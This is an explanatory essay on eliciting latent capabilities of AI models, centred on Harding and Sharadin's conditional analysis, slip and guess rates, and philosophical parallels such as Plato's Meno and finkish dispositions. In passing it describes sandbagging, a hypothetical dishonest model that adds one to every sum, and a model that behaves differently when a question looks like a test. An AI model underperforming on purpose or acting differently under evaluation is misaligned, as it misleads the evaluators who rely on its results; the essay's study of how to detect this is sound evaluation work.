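# Eliciting latent capabilities of AI models without overstating them

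## What it means to say that a model can do something

Capability elicitation is the practice of changing how one tests an AI model to learn what the model can do, as distinct from what it happened to do on one test. It matters most for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Their answers depend heavily on wording, available tools and settings that most users never see, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the evaluator asked the question badly. Evaluators therefore change the question, the tools or the model itself and check whether the score rises. But these changes can give the model the ability the evaluator hoped to find, and the higher score then overstates what the model could do before the changes.

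In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Popular chat assistants recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a small pilot reported in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres. All twenty answers recommended walking. Jo then added an instruction to act as an expert adviser and to write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. With this instruction, seventeen of twenty answers recommended driving, although it contained no new facts about the car.

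The first twenty failures were probably not due to missing knowledge, since nobody gave the model that knowledge before it began to answer correctly. Jo suggests that the bare question leads straight from "100 metres" to "walk", whereas writing down the task puts the car into the text that the rest of the answer has to continue. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the written task was about the car in all seventeen correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers with similar traps, also attributes such failures to knowledge that the model has but does not activate. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion after examining the internal states of two other models.

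The seventeen successes also deserve some suspicion. A model could answer "drive" because it took the car into account, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple check: ask the same question about a person who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Walking is then the sensible choice, but a model with that tendency will still answer "drive". Jo's pilot included no such question, so it cannot fully separate the two explanations.

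### The model and its surroundings

A capability is something a model can do, and a latent capability is one it does not show under ordinary testing. Elicitation is any change meant to bring out a latent capability. Jo's added instruction is a mild form of elicitation, and stronger forms change the model's tools, training or internal states.

To say what a model can do, one has to decide what counts as part of the model. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the mathematical function at the core of a language model, which takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. They call everything else the background conditions: the step that cuts text into tokens, the rule that picks the next token from the scores, any hidden instructions from the company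 that runs the service, and the wording of the question. For a person who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries, the background conditions would include the lighting, the time allowed for each vase and permission to pick it up.

Testing a model always requires choosing how to word the prompt and what rule to use for picking tokens. A plain question in a chat window is one set of conditions among many, and there is no special reason to think it shows what the model is really like.

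A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. With a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the error message and try to fix the error, instead of having to write the program correctly on the first try. Harding and Sharadin ordinarily count scaffolding as a background condition, but they concede that a very elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model. A claim about ability should therefore state whether it applies to the model alone or to the model together with its scaffold.

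Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples or rewards. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so strictly speaking the evaluator is then testing a different model. Harding and Sharadin nevertheless accept that if very little training is enough to produce a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

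All of this assumes that the test is the obstacle. A model may instead be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A clearer question helps a model that has misread the task, but it may not help one that has the right answer available and deliberately gives a wrong one.

### Competence and performance

Linguists studied a similar gap between ability and behaviour long before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim". The same speaker will probably stumble over "The letter the clerk the mayor hired lost arrived", which means that the mayor hired a clerk, the clerk lost a letter, and the letter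 arrived. The speaker knows the grammar, but the sentence overloads their working memory. Failures like these, which have some cause other than a lack of the ability, are called performance errors. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone brought the distinction between performance and competence to artificial intelligence. Researchers had cited the bizarre mistakes of image-recognition systems as proof that these systems process images quite differently from people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, replied that a difference in behaviour is weak evidence of a difference in underlying capacity until we account for the constraints on both people and machines. An image classifier that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" may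 have had to choose from a fixed list with no option for "none of these". People who have to choose from such a list tend to pick the same label as the machine more often than chance would predict.

Firestone takes the study of infants and animals as the model for a fair comparison. Babies drop their toys with no sign of expecting them to fall, but this could reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. So psychologists switched to a test that needs no hands, showing infants objects that rest on a surface and objects that float in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which showed that they already had a competence their handling of toys had not revealed.

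Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is absent. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because the vocal tract could not explain this failure, the case for a missing competence became stronger. Failed elicitation can be useful in the same way, since a model's wrong answer after a serious attempt to remove obstacles is better evidence that it lacks an ability than a wrong answer to the first question tried.

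Firestone calls such tests "species-fair". They may impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or set each a task that suits it. He grants that the exact status of the distinction is still debated. Applying it to machines is also awkward because somebody has to decide which limits are superficial. For example, limited working memory is superficial to a linguist who studies grammar, but it matters to someone hiring a simultaneous interpreter.

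Performance can also overstate competence. An anxious student who has learnt the material can freeze and fail the exam, while a student who has seen the answer sheet can pass without having learnt anything. Firestone calls these cases "competence without performance" and "performance without competence". A language model may literally have seen the answers. Models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and if a published test was in the collection, a model can reproduce the answers from memory. Elicitation helps a model show what it has learnt, but when applied carelessly, it gives the model the answers.

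### Two errors, and who pays for them

An evaluator can thus miss an ability a model has or credit it with one it lacks. The science of educational testing has terms for how these errors arise. *Position* (Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson, 2025), which urges AI evaluators to borrow from that science, describes a family of statistical models in which every question has a slip probability, *s*, and a guess probability, *g*. The slip probability is the chance that a test-taker who has all the necessary skills still answers wrongly. The guess probability is the chance that one who lacks some of them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut.

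The slip rate *s* and the guess rate *g* determine how much an answer is worth as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a wrong answer multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by *s* / (1 − *g*), and a right answer multiplies them by (1 − *s*) / *g*. Suppose an evaluator starts out 50 per cent confident that the model has the ability. If the prompt is so badly worded that a capable model slips nine times in ten, while an incapable one guesses right one time in twenty, a wrong answer lowers the estimate only to about 49 per cent. Now suppose the prompt is heavily reworked, so that a capable model slips only one time in twenty but an incapable one gets the answer right nine times in ten. Scores will be much higher, but a right answer raises the estimate only to about 51 per cent.

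Good elicitation lowers *s*, the chance that a model with the ability fails, without changing *g*, the chance that a model without it succeeds. We can't determine either number from a score alone, and a score can rise because *s* fell or because *g* rose. To estimate *g*, we can give the same treatment to a model that certainly lacks the ability and measure how often it succeeds.

Repeating the same test is not enough to rule out performance errors. Theories of human testing usually treat mistakes as random noise that averages out over many answers, but Jo and Wilson object that language models' mistakes shift systematically with phrasing, settings and context. If a question's wording happens to cause an error, the model can repeat that error in all twenty answers, as in the car wash example.

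Whether it is worse to miss an ability or to overstate it depends on who is asking. A safety evaluator may want to know whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. If the evaluator misses the ability, the developer may release the model without adequate safeguards, and people who had no part in the test may be harmed. Overstating the ability can hold back a useful product or make the next warning less credible, but these losses are usually easier to repair. The standard of success also depends on the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern, so less reliability is required than usual.

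For somebody buying a model to answer customers' questions, however, overstating an ability is worse than missing one. A buyer who misses an ability may pass over a good deal, but one who overstates it pays for something that works in the seller's demonstration and fails in use. The car-wash question is again an example. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-step instruction that worked on its own with a later Claude model mostly stopped working inside a long prompt of the kind that commercial products use. A seller who said the model could answer the question and a buyer who complained that it usually didn't would both have been right.

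A scientist has no clear preference between underestimating and overestimating what a system can do. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a certain kind of system cannot learn a certain kind of rule may abandon work that would have succeeded. If they wrongly conclude that it can, others will spend years explaining an ability that does not exist. Either mistake mostly harms the people who build on the result.

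These parties can disagree about the same system without anyone being wrong. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful answer. The product, which combines the model and the filter, cannot produce hate speech, but the model alone can. A safety evaluator worried that someone could steal the model or that the filter could break has reason to care about the model.

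### Success under some conditions

Most evaluators use a definition of ability that they seldom state. As Harding and Sharadin reconstruct it, a model can do a task if and only if there is *some* set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across a range of suitable questions. Success must be reliable to exclude flukes. A program that output random text would eventually answer any chemistry question correctly, but no one would say it knows chemistry.

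Much of what the word "some" adds to this definition is useful. It stops a clumsy prompt from counting as proof of incapacity, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not lose an ability when a user asks a question carelessly and regain it when the user adds an instruction. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, in Firestone's sense. If two models respond well to different styles of prompt, each may have its own prompt, whereas a single shared prompt would favour one of them.

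A single success can establish that a model can do a task under some set of conditions, but no number of failures can rule this out, because there is always another prompt to try. An evaluator who reports that a model cannot do something has only shown that a particular search failed to find such conditions, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

The more serious danger is that "some" sets no limit on what the conditions may contain. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct but doesn't show that the model can add. This trick works for only one sum, so it arguably fails the test of reliability. But a prompting strategy is any procedure for turning questions into inputs, and the definition allows one that works out each sum beforehand and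 puts the result in the prompt. A model that merely copies would then "add" with perfect reliability. Real prompts are rarely so blatant, but a worked example that resembles the test question too closely, or a hint that rules out all but one option, also gives away part of the answer.

Luck can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On a test of ten questions, its chance of getting nine or more right is about 1 in 93. If an evaluator tries a hundred prompts, with new tosses for each, the chance that at least one prompt scores nine or more is about two in three. If the evaluator reports only that prompt, it will seem to have elicited a real capability. The evaluator can check by running the prompt again on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it. The coin-tossing model will on average get half of them right.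 This check won't detect a prompt that supplies the answers through a general procedure, such as a method for working out sums, because the procedure also works on the new questions.

So the definition needs to restrict which successes count. Harding and Sharadin keep the word "some" but count only answers the model gave while trying to do the task. Requiring success under ideal conditions risks treating a model that guesses as one that knows, even though the requirement sounds stricter.

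## Harding and Sharadin's test, which counts only answers where the model tried

Harding and Sharadin proposed the conditional analysis of model abilities in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2024. Roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Much of the paper works out what "reliably" and "tried" can mean for a program that may not want anything.

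Harding and Sharadin lead up to their test with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he is right about one vase, he may have guessed, so an account of ability has to require success over a range of cases, which they call reliability. Their extreme example of a lucky guesser is an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, it will start its answer to 23 + 34 with "57" about once in 100,000 attempts.

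Harding and Sharadin also require an account of capability to distinguish competence from performance, since a person doesn't lose a skill when the room is too dark to use it. They cite several changes that raise language models' scores without retraining. For example, splitting the input into tokens differently helped on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

Their remaining requirement is non-coincidence. Kevin could judge every vase correctly without being able to recognise forgeries. He may have seen all these vases before and remembered the labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the battered ones happen to be the fakes. Language models can also succeed in these ways. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it tended to answer "yes" when the two shared enough words. That rule fails on "the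 clerk thanked the mayor" and "the mayor thanked the clerk", and BERT's scores fell when researchers wrote examples to defeat such rules. Researchers also found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect questions.

A shortcut disqualifies Kevin only if it could fail on some vases. If he had memorised every Ming vase, or if his rule of thumb worked on all of them, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he can detect forgeries. And if an auctioneer only shows him vases he has seen before, he can do the job the auctioneer gives him without having the general skill.

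Most evaluators define a capability as success under some set of background conditions. This definition allows for the dark room and excludes most lucky guesses, but it doesn't address Kevin's memory, which the idea of trying has to account for.

### What trying amounts to

Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have analysed human abilities as conditionals. On this analysis, you can swim if you would swim were you to try. Harding and Sharadin build this conditional into the usual definition. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output is correct. They call the "if" part "trying", but they don't mind whether that word is accurate. Similarly, we can explain a chess program's move by saying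 that it threatens the queen, without taking a view on the program's desires.

A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so an evaluator can test one by changing the question. Harding and Sharadin propose checking that the output changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and that it stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter.

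A model might answer "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first check, because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model instructed "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60" may also answer 57, but it will probably give a different number when the question is reworded, which fails the second check.

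| What produces the answer | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 + 34, reworded | Attempt at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| "Output a random number between 50 and 60" | 57, by luck | Probably different | Probably different | No |
| Refusing every sum | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | No |
| Adding, then adding one more | 58 | 59 | 58 | Yes |

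The first three rows follow Harding and Sharadin's examples. The refusing model and the model that adds one too many are not in their paper, and the latter raises a problem discussed below.

One rewording is a weak check. If the model picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it will repeat 57 by luck one time in eleven. With three rewordings, the chance that it repeats 57 every time falls to one in 1,331.

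The result also depends on which part of the prompt the evaluator changes. With the procedure that works out every sum beforehand, the prompt for 24 + 34 would begin "Whatever I ask, output 58". An evaluator who changes the numbers in the sum and reruns the procedure will see the answer change from 57 to 58, just as if the model were adding. To detect the copying, the evaluator has to change the number in the instruction and leave the sum alone. Harding and Sharadin suggest nearly this for the simpler prompt, to confirm the rival explanation that the model is repeating what the user asked for.

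### The protocol

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each of them.
3. Put every question to the model and record its outputs.
4. Check whether each output was an attempt at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and throw away the outputs that were not.
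5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the questions that remain, conclude that it has the ability. If there is none, conclude that it lacks it.

The second half of step 5 needs caution because a failed search may have missed an ability the model has. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes automating the search by having an optimiser tune prompts made of numbers instead of words. A stronger search is less likely to miss an ability, but it also gives the optimiser room to put the answer into the prompt, so the checks in step 4 matter more.

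Step 4 is the new part. What it changes is easiest to see by splitting up an ordinary test score:

P(correct) = P(tries) × P(correct | tries) + P(doesn't try) × P(correct | doesn't try)

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, measures the left-hand side. Harding and Sharadin define ability in terms of P(correct | tries), the chance of success given an attempt. The last term covers answers that are correct by coincidence, and step 4 removes it.

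They use this split to explain what safety training does. Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes harmful answers rare, but a little further training or a cleverly written prompt brings them back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that safety training mostly lowers P(tries) and leaves P(correct | tries) unchanged. For example, a hypothetical model that attempts a harmful task 90 per cent of the time and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts scores 72 per cent overall. If training cuts its attempt rate to 1 per cent, its score drops below 1 per cent, but it is as capable as before.

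Harding and Sharadin sort prompting methods the same way. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps the model try the right task. Asking it to reason step by step, they argue, doesn't change whether it tries but makes success more likely. The car-wash question is harder to classify. A model that recommends walking both to someone washing a car and to someone buying a gift card fails the first check, because the errand should affect the answer. On Harding and Sharadin's test, the model isn't trying to plan the errand and may only be judging whether the distance is walkable. Jo's instruction to write out the task first asked for a kind of step-by-step reasoning, but it seems to have worked by changing which question the model answered.

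### Deciding what belongs to the model

The definition lets the background conditions vary but holds the model fixed, so the result depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin treat this as largely a matter of convention. Their rule is that evaluators may count whatever they hold fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of that model. Researchers sometimes vary how text is divided into tokens, so Harding and Sharadin count even that as a background condition. The particular chips that run the model could in principle count as part of it, but people rarely make claims about what a model can do on one set of chips.

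Tools raise a problem that the paper doesn't address. If a language model does sums with a calculator, its answers will change with the numbers but not with the wording, and they will be right, so they pass both checks. If the calculator counts as a background condition, the model reliably adds when it tries under those conditions, and the definition attributes the calculator's arithmetic to the model alone. Requiring the model to try doesn't help, because it is trying to add. Harding and Sharadin's remark that very elaborate scaffolding creates a new model suggests an answer, but a calculator is hardly elaborate. It seems safer to settle in advance which tools may vary, and to attribute the ability to the model and its tools together when the tools perform the task.

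Harding and Sharadin allow narrower claims about what a model can do in one deployment, because the company has already fixed most of the conditions for a product. Someone testing a web chat service would vary only the prompts and keep everything else as the company set it. The two checks should also use only changes that could occur when people use the service. If all its customers write in English, an evaluator shouldn't discard an answer because it changed when the question was in Welsh.

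### A model that is always one too high

The discussion so far has assumed that a model either attempts the task or visibly does something else. But a dishonest model could work out the correct sum and then add one, answering 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34. Rewording the question wouldn't change its answers, so it would pass both checks. Step 4 would keep its answers as attempts at addition, and step 5 would mark them all wrong. The test would therefore count the model as trying to add and failing, although a program that reliably produces the sum plus one has presumably found the sum.

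The fault is that the two checks test only whether the answer changes, not whether it changes to the number that the explanation predicts. The underlying definition requires the *best* explanation. "It gives the sum plus one" predicts every answer exactly, whereas "it is adding" predicts every answer wrongly, so the definition rules out "it is adding" even though the behavioural test does not. Harding and Sharadin allow for this. They present the two checks as only one way to apply the definition, and say that the evaluator has to look for changes for which the rival explanations predict different results.

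An evaluator could compare the rival explanations by how probable each makes the answers. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes such a framework, in which belief in an ability depends on how plausible different computational strategies were at the outset and how well each explains the results. Suppose ten answers in a row are exactly one too high. A careless adder that makes this slip in 5 per cent of sums would produce that run with a probability of about one in ten trillion, whereas a model that always adds one would be certain to produce it.

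This deals with careless mistakes, but not consistent ones. A model with a bug that adds one to its answers would give the same ten answers as a model that adds one on purpose. Similarly, children who forget to carry answer 55 to 27 + 38, and "adds the digits and drops the carry" predicts their work better than "adds". If the best explanation always determines what someone is trying to do, these children aren't trying to add, and their mistakes don't count against them. Harding and Sharadin want it to be possible to try and fail, so they would have to exclude explanations that merely describe the mistake, but their paper gives no rule for telling those from a real change of goal.

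Testing the model under other conditions may show whether it can add. If it adds one to its answer only when a question looks like a test, the evaluator can put the same addition problem inside a shopping list, and a right answer there is evidence that it can add. The change from 58 to 57 would also fail the second check, which would show that the test answers were not plain addition. If the model adds one everywhere, the evaluator has to look inside it. Harding and Sharadin allow success to depend on a model's internal states, so an evaluator could look for the correct sum at some stage before the output.

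### When there is nothing left to count

Suppose the evaluator accepts "sum plus one" as the best explanation and discards all of the dishonest model's answers. No attempts at addition remain. The definition says that if the model tries, it succeeds, and in elementary logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Read this way, the definition implies that a model that never tries can do everything. *Space of Reasons and Mathematical Model* (2020) reports this as a familiar objection to if-then definitions of dispositions such as solubility, since anything that never touches water would count as soluble.

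Harding and Sharadin invented UNIFORM as an example of a model with almost no abilities. Its answers change with every rewording, so step 4 discards practically all of them, and the model passes the test only because the condition "if it tries" is never met. Harding and Sharadin could reply that the conditional concerns what *would* happen if the model tried. That is the more natural reading, but it is hard to see what would make such a claim true or false for UNIFORM. In the protocol, its success rate is zero out of zero, which an evaluator should report as no result.

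Harding and Sharadin discuss a closely related problem. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of the model, even though it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. They are unsure whether the quoted sentence would have a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "trying". The same difficulty arises for people who would do something if they tried but are unable to try.

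The repair they mention comes from Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan, who proposed it in 2017 for human abilities. On this version, you can do a thing if *some* action is practically available to you and trying that action would typically lead you to do the thing. Harding and Sharadin measure how available an action is to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. A perfectly trained model gives hate speech practically no probability, so no action available to it would lead it to produce hate speech and, on this version, it no longer has the ability.

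The repair creates a problem that they don't discuss. Under the procedure that writes the answer into every prompt, almost any language model can copy the number, and if it tried to, it would typically produce the correct sum. The repaired definition therefore counts the model as able to add, although the trying clause was meant to exclude this kind of coincidence. The definition could require the model to try the task itself whenever it is able to, but that would bring back much of the original definition.

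Evaluators will more often meet a model that tries only some of the time. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result is weaker the more outputs step 4 discards, and that claims of ability deserve caution when a model tries only on a very narrow range of questions. Part of the reason is sample size. If three attempts remain, a model that succeeds only 37 per cent of the time will still get all three right about one time in twenty. By the same standard, ruling out a success rate below 95 per cent takes about sixty successes in sixty attempts.

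Discarding answers that don't look like real attempts may also remove evidence of what the model can't do, because a model that can't do a task often looks just like one that isn't trying. Suppose a test has forty sums with two-digit numbers and sixty with six-digit numbers, and the model adds the short ones correctly but guesses at the long ones. Its guesses change when the wording changes, so they fail the second check and the evaluator discards them. The model then scores forty out of forty, even though it can't add six-digit numbers.

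Figures in *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) suggest that this happens. The paper tested whether language models can distinguish what an automated verifier of AI agents can check from what it can't, and reworded the cases without changing their meaning. One of Anthropic's Opus models reversed its label on 28 per cent of the borderline cases, against 6 per cent of the clear ones. The paper concludes that a model which does this isn't tracking a real property of the case. That may be right for the borderline cases, but the model kept its label on nearly all the clear ones, and it would be odd to say that it stopped trying only when the question became hard.

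The result also depends on how the prompt is reworded. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, paraphrasing reversed 15 per cent of the borderline labels, which was not reliably more than the 8 per cent for clear cases. Varying the prompt template reversed 44 per cent of the borderline labels. An evaluator could therefore keep most of GPT-4o's borderline answers or discard nearly half of them, depending on which harmless change they used. Evaluators therefore have good reason to fix the test in advance, as step 4 requires, and to publish how many answers they discard. The choice of what to discard also affects the published scores of real agents.

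It helps to report results for each kind of question separately. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over "slices", groups of questions with similar conditions, partly because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from a scoring program that misreads the answer. With the two lengths of sum in separate slices, the evaluator would see forty successes in one and no answers that count in the other.

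### The limits Harding and Sharadin state

The first limit Harding and Sharadin list is that the two checks look only at behaviour, so they cannot distinguish abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. They suspect that this applies to many abilities of interest to philosophers. For example, the checks might not distinguish real understanding of language from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together.

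The second check also requires a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, which some tasks don't allow. In translation, for example, any change to the sentence may change the correct answer. And when the evaluator suspects that the model has memorised answers, it is unclear how much rewording is needed to make the question different enough from the memorised text, especially if the developer keeps the training data secret.

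Finally, behaviour never settles which explanation is best. When we test a language model, we can't rely on the many assumptions we can make about how people think. Harding and Sharadin therefore expect that in some cases an evaluator will have to intervene on a model's internal states and see how this affects its answers.

### Fair comparisons between models

To compare two models, Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions under which each does best and setting those results side by side.

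Tailoring prompts to each model departs from the common practice of giving all models the same prompts. HELM, a large evaluation project that Percy Liang and colleagues described in 2022, followed that practice on the grounds that prompting is part of user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what users get from a model is a separate question from what it can do. They expect their test to exclude tailored prompts that contain the answers, because it counts only answers where the model tried. But it doesn't exclude luck, which favours whichever model the evaluators tested with more prompts.

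Excluding questions a model didn't try can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 right, while another attempts all 100 and gets 90 right. The first scores higher on attempted questions, 95 per cent to 90, although the second solved more than twice as many. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries when the concern is what it will do in practice, but comparisons of ability need that figure too.

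Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes another way to compare models, published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers build an "ability profile" of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and use it to explain the model's failures and predict its success on unfamiliar tasks. Evaluators can check a profile by comparing its predictions with the model's results on new tasks, which they can't do with a single best score.

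### Definitions without trying

Published replies that directly address the conditional analysis are hard to find. Several later papers define capability for their own purposes, but their definitions don't mention whether the model tries.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) requires only that a model's probability of giving a correct answer exceed a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. UNIFORM falls below this threshold on the sum 23 + 34, but a model that follows an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60 exceeds it, with a one in eleven chance of answering 57. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum for reliable success, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. A high enough minimum excludes the model that picks random numbers, but a model that copies the answer from its prompt would still pass.

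*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to Harding and Sharadin. It requires a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, to stay clearly above a baseline and hold up under small changes in wording. Averaging over prompts prevents one unusually successful prompt from earning a model credit. The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by steering the model's internal states, from absent ones, which need training. But the model that always adds one and a model that refuses both score zero on this measure, so the definition doesn't distinguish failing from not trying.

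There is a deeper disagreement about whether an ability is something inside the model at all. Harding and Sharadin treat Kevin's skill as a feature of his mind that stays the same while his performance varies, and they hope that research on models' internals will find a counterpart to trying. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) doubts that anyone has justified talking about language models in this way, and argues that people who treat a capability as a real cause of test results have to show that the cause exists. It prefers the nomological account, an approach from psychological testing that defines a term such as "reasoning ability" by its lawlike connections with other abilities and with observable results. To find out whether the model that always answers one too high can add, an evaluator using this approach would look at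 how it does on subtraction, shopping bills and other tasks related to addition, and would not need to decide what the model was trying to do.

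## How an idealised test turns a guesser into a knower

Harding and Sharadin define an ability by what a model would do if it tried. A much older idea, found in Plato's *Meno*, is that people already know whatever they would get right if someone questioned them well enough. *Plato: Meno*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates the dialogue to about 385 BCE.

In the dialogue, Socrates wants to show his companion Meno that learning is really recollection of what the soul already knew. He calls over one of Meno's household slaves, "the boy" in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, and draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet. Socrates draws that square and gets him to see that its area is sixteen square feet, not eight. The boy then tries three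 feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so the diagonals enclose a tilted square. When he asks how large it is, the boy says he doesn't understand, so Socrates breaks the question up. Each diagonal cuts one of the original squares in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and an original square contains two, so the tilted square is twice as large. Its side is the diagonal of the original, about 2.83 feet, which the boy would never have found by guessing whole numbers.

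Socrates concedes that the boy doesn't yet have knowledge, only true opinions that the questions have stirred up "like a dream". But he claims that if the boy were "repeatedly asked these same questions in a variety of forms", he would come to understand the matter as exactly as anyone. Socrates concludes that the boy had the knowledge in him all along.

Socrates' questions may have taught the boy the answer rather than revealed that he already knew it. The boy does the counting himself, and he says no when Socrates asks whether four times is the same as double. But Socrates introduced the diagonal, the one idea the problem needs, while the boy's own attempts for the side were four feet and three feet. The conversation is good evidence that he could count and follow a proof, but very weak evidence that he could have found the proof or had ever known it.

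Socrates checks one rival explanation by asking whether anyone has taught the boy geometry. Meno, in whose house the boy was born, says that nobody has. An evaluator who searches a model's training data for the test questions is making the same check. But it only rules out teaching before the conversation, and the obvious suspicion is that Socrates taught the boy during it. Giving the boy a new square to double, without a drawing, would show whether he can do it now but not when he became able to. Socrates also couldn't compare him with someone who lacks the knowledge, because on his theory everyone has it. He adds, without testing it, that the boy could do the same with all of geometry, and soon afterwards admits that he can't confidently assert most of his argument.

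### Conditions that create the ability

Suppose we turned Socrates' claim into a definition, so that people know something if they would answer correctly under ideal questioning. The definition should describe people as they are before the questioning. But good questions can teach, so people may have learned the answer by the time they give it.

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, called the general mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a statement in terms of what would happen if some event occurred, while overlooking that the event could itself make the statement true or false. For example, we might define "you are awake" as "you would say 'yes' if somebody loudly asked whether you were awake". A light sleeper would wake up and say "yes", so the definition counts the sleeper as awake.

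Idealising can also remove what we wanted to measure. Some philosophers hold that what you have reason to do depends on what a fully informed version of you would want. This test misses your reasons to look things up, because a fully informed person has none. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes David Sobel's warning that reasons people have because they aren't ideal may "get lost or altered". Sobel would instead ask what the ideal version would advise the actual person to do. Elicitation can similarly go wrong if training meant to bring out one skill damages another.

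The philosopher C. B. Martin published the best-known example in 1994. Suppose we define a live wire as one that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects the touch and makes the wire live "for the duration of the contact" (quoted in Hájek, *Minkish Dispositions*). The wire is therefore live during every test, even though it is dead the rest of the time. The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead as soon as something touches it. Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that an ordinary circuit-breaker does much the same.

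A disposition is a tendency such as fragility, and Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test. The dead wire is the opposite case, because it lacks the disposition but would gain it when tested. An evaluator should worry about both cases, since a test that supplies an ability overstates what the model could do before, and a test that removes one understates it.

Lewis repairs the definition by counting a glass as fragile only if, before the test, it has some property that would combine with the blow to break it, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. The dead wire has no such property until the machine acts, so it doesn't count as live. By the same standard, the boy could double a square only if something he already had, rather than something he got from Socrates, would have led him to the answer. Training that teaches a model a new skill also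 fails this standard, because the weight changes that produce the skill happen during the elicitation.

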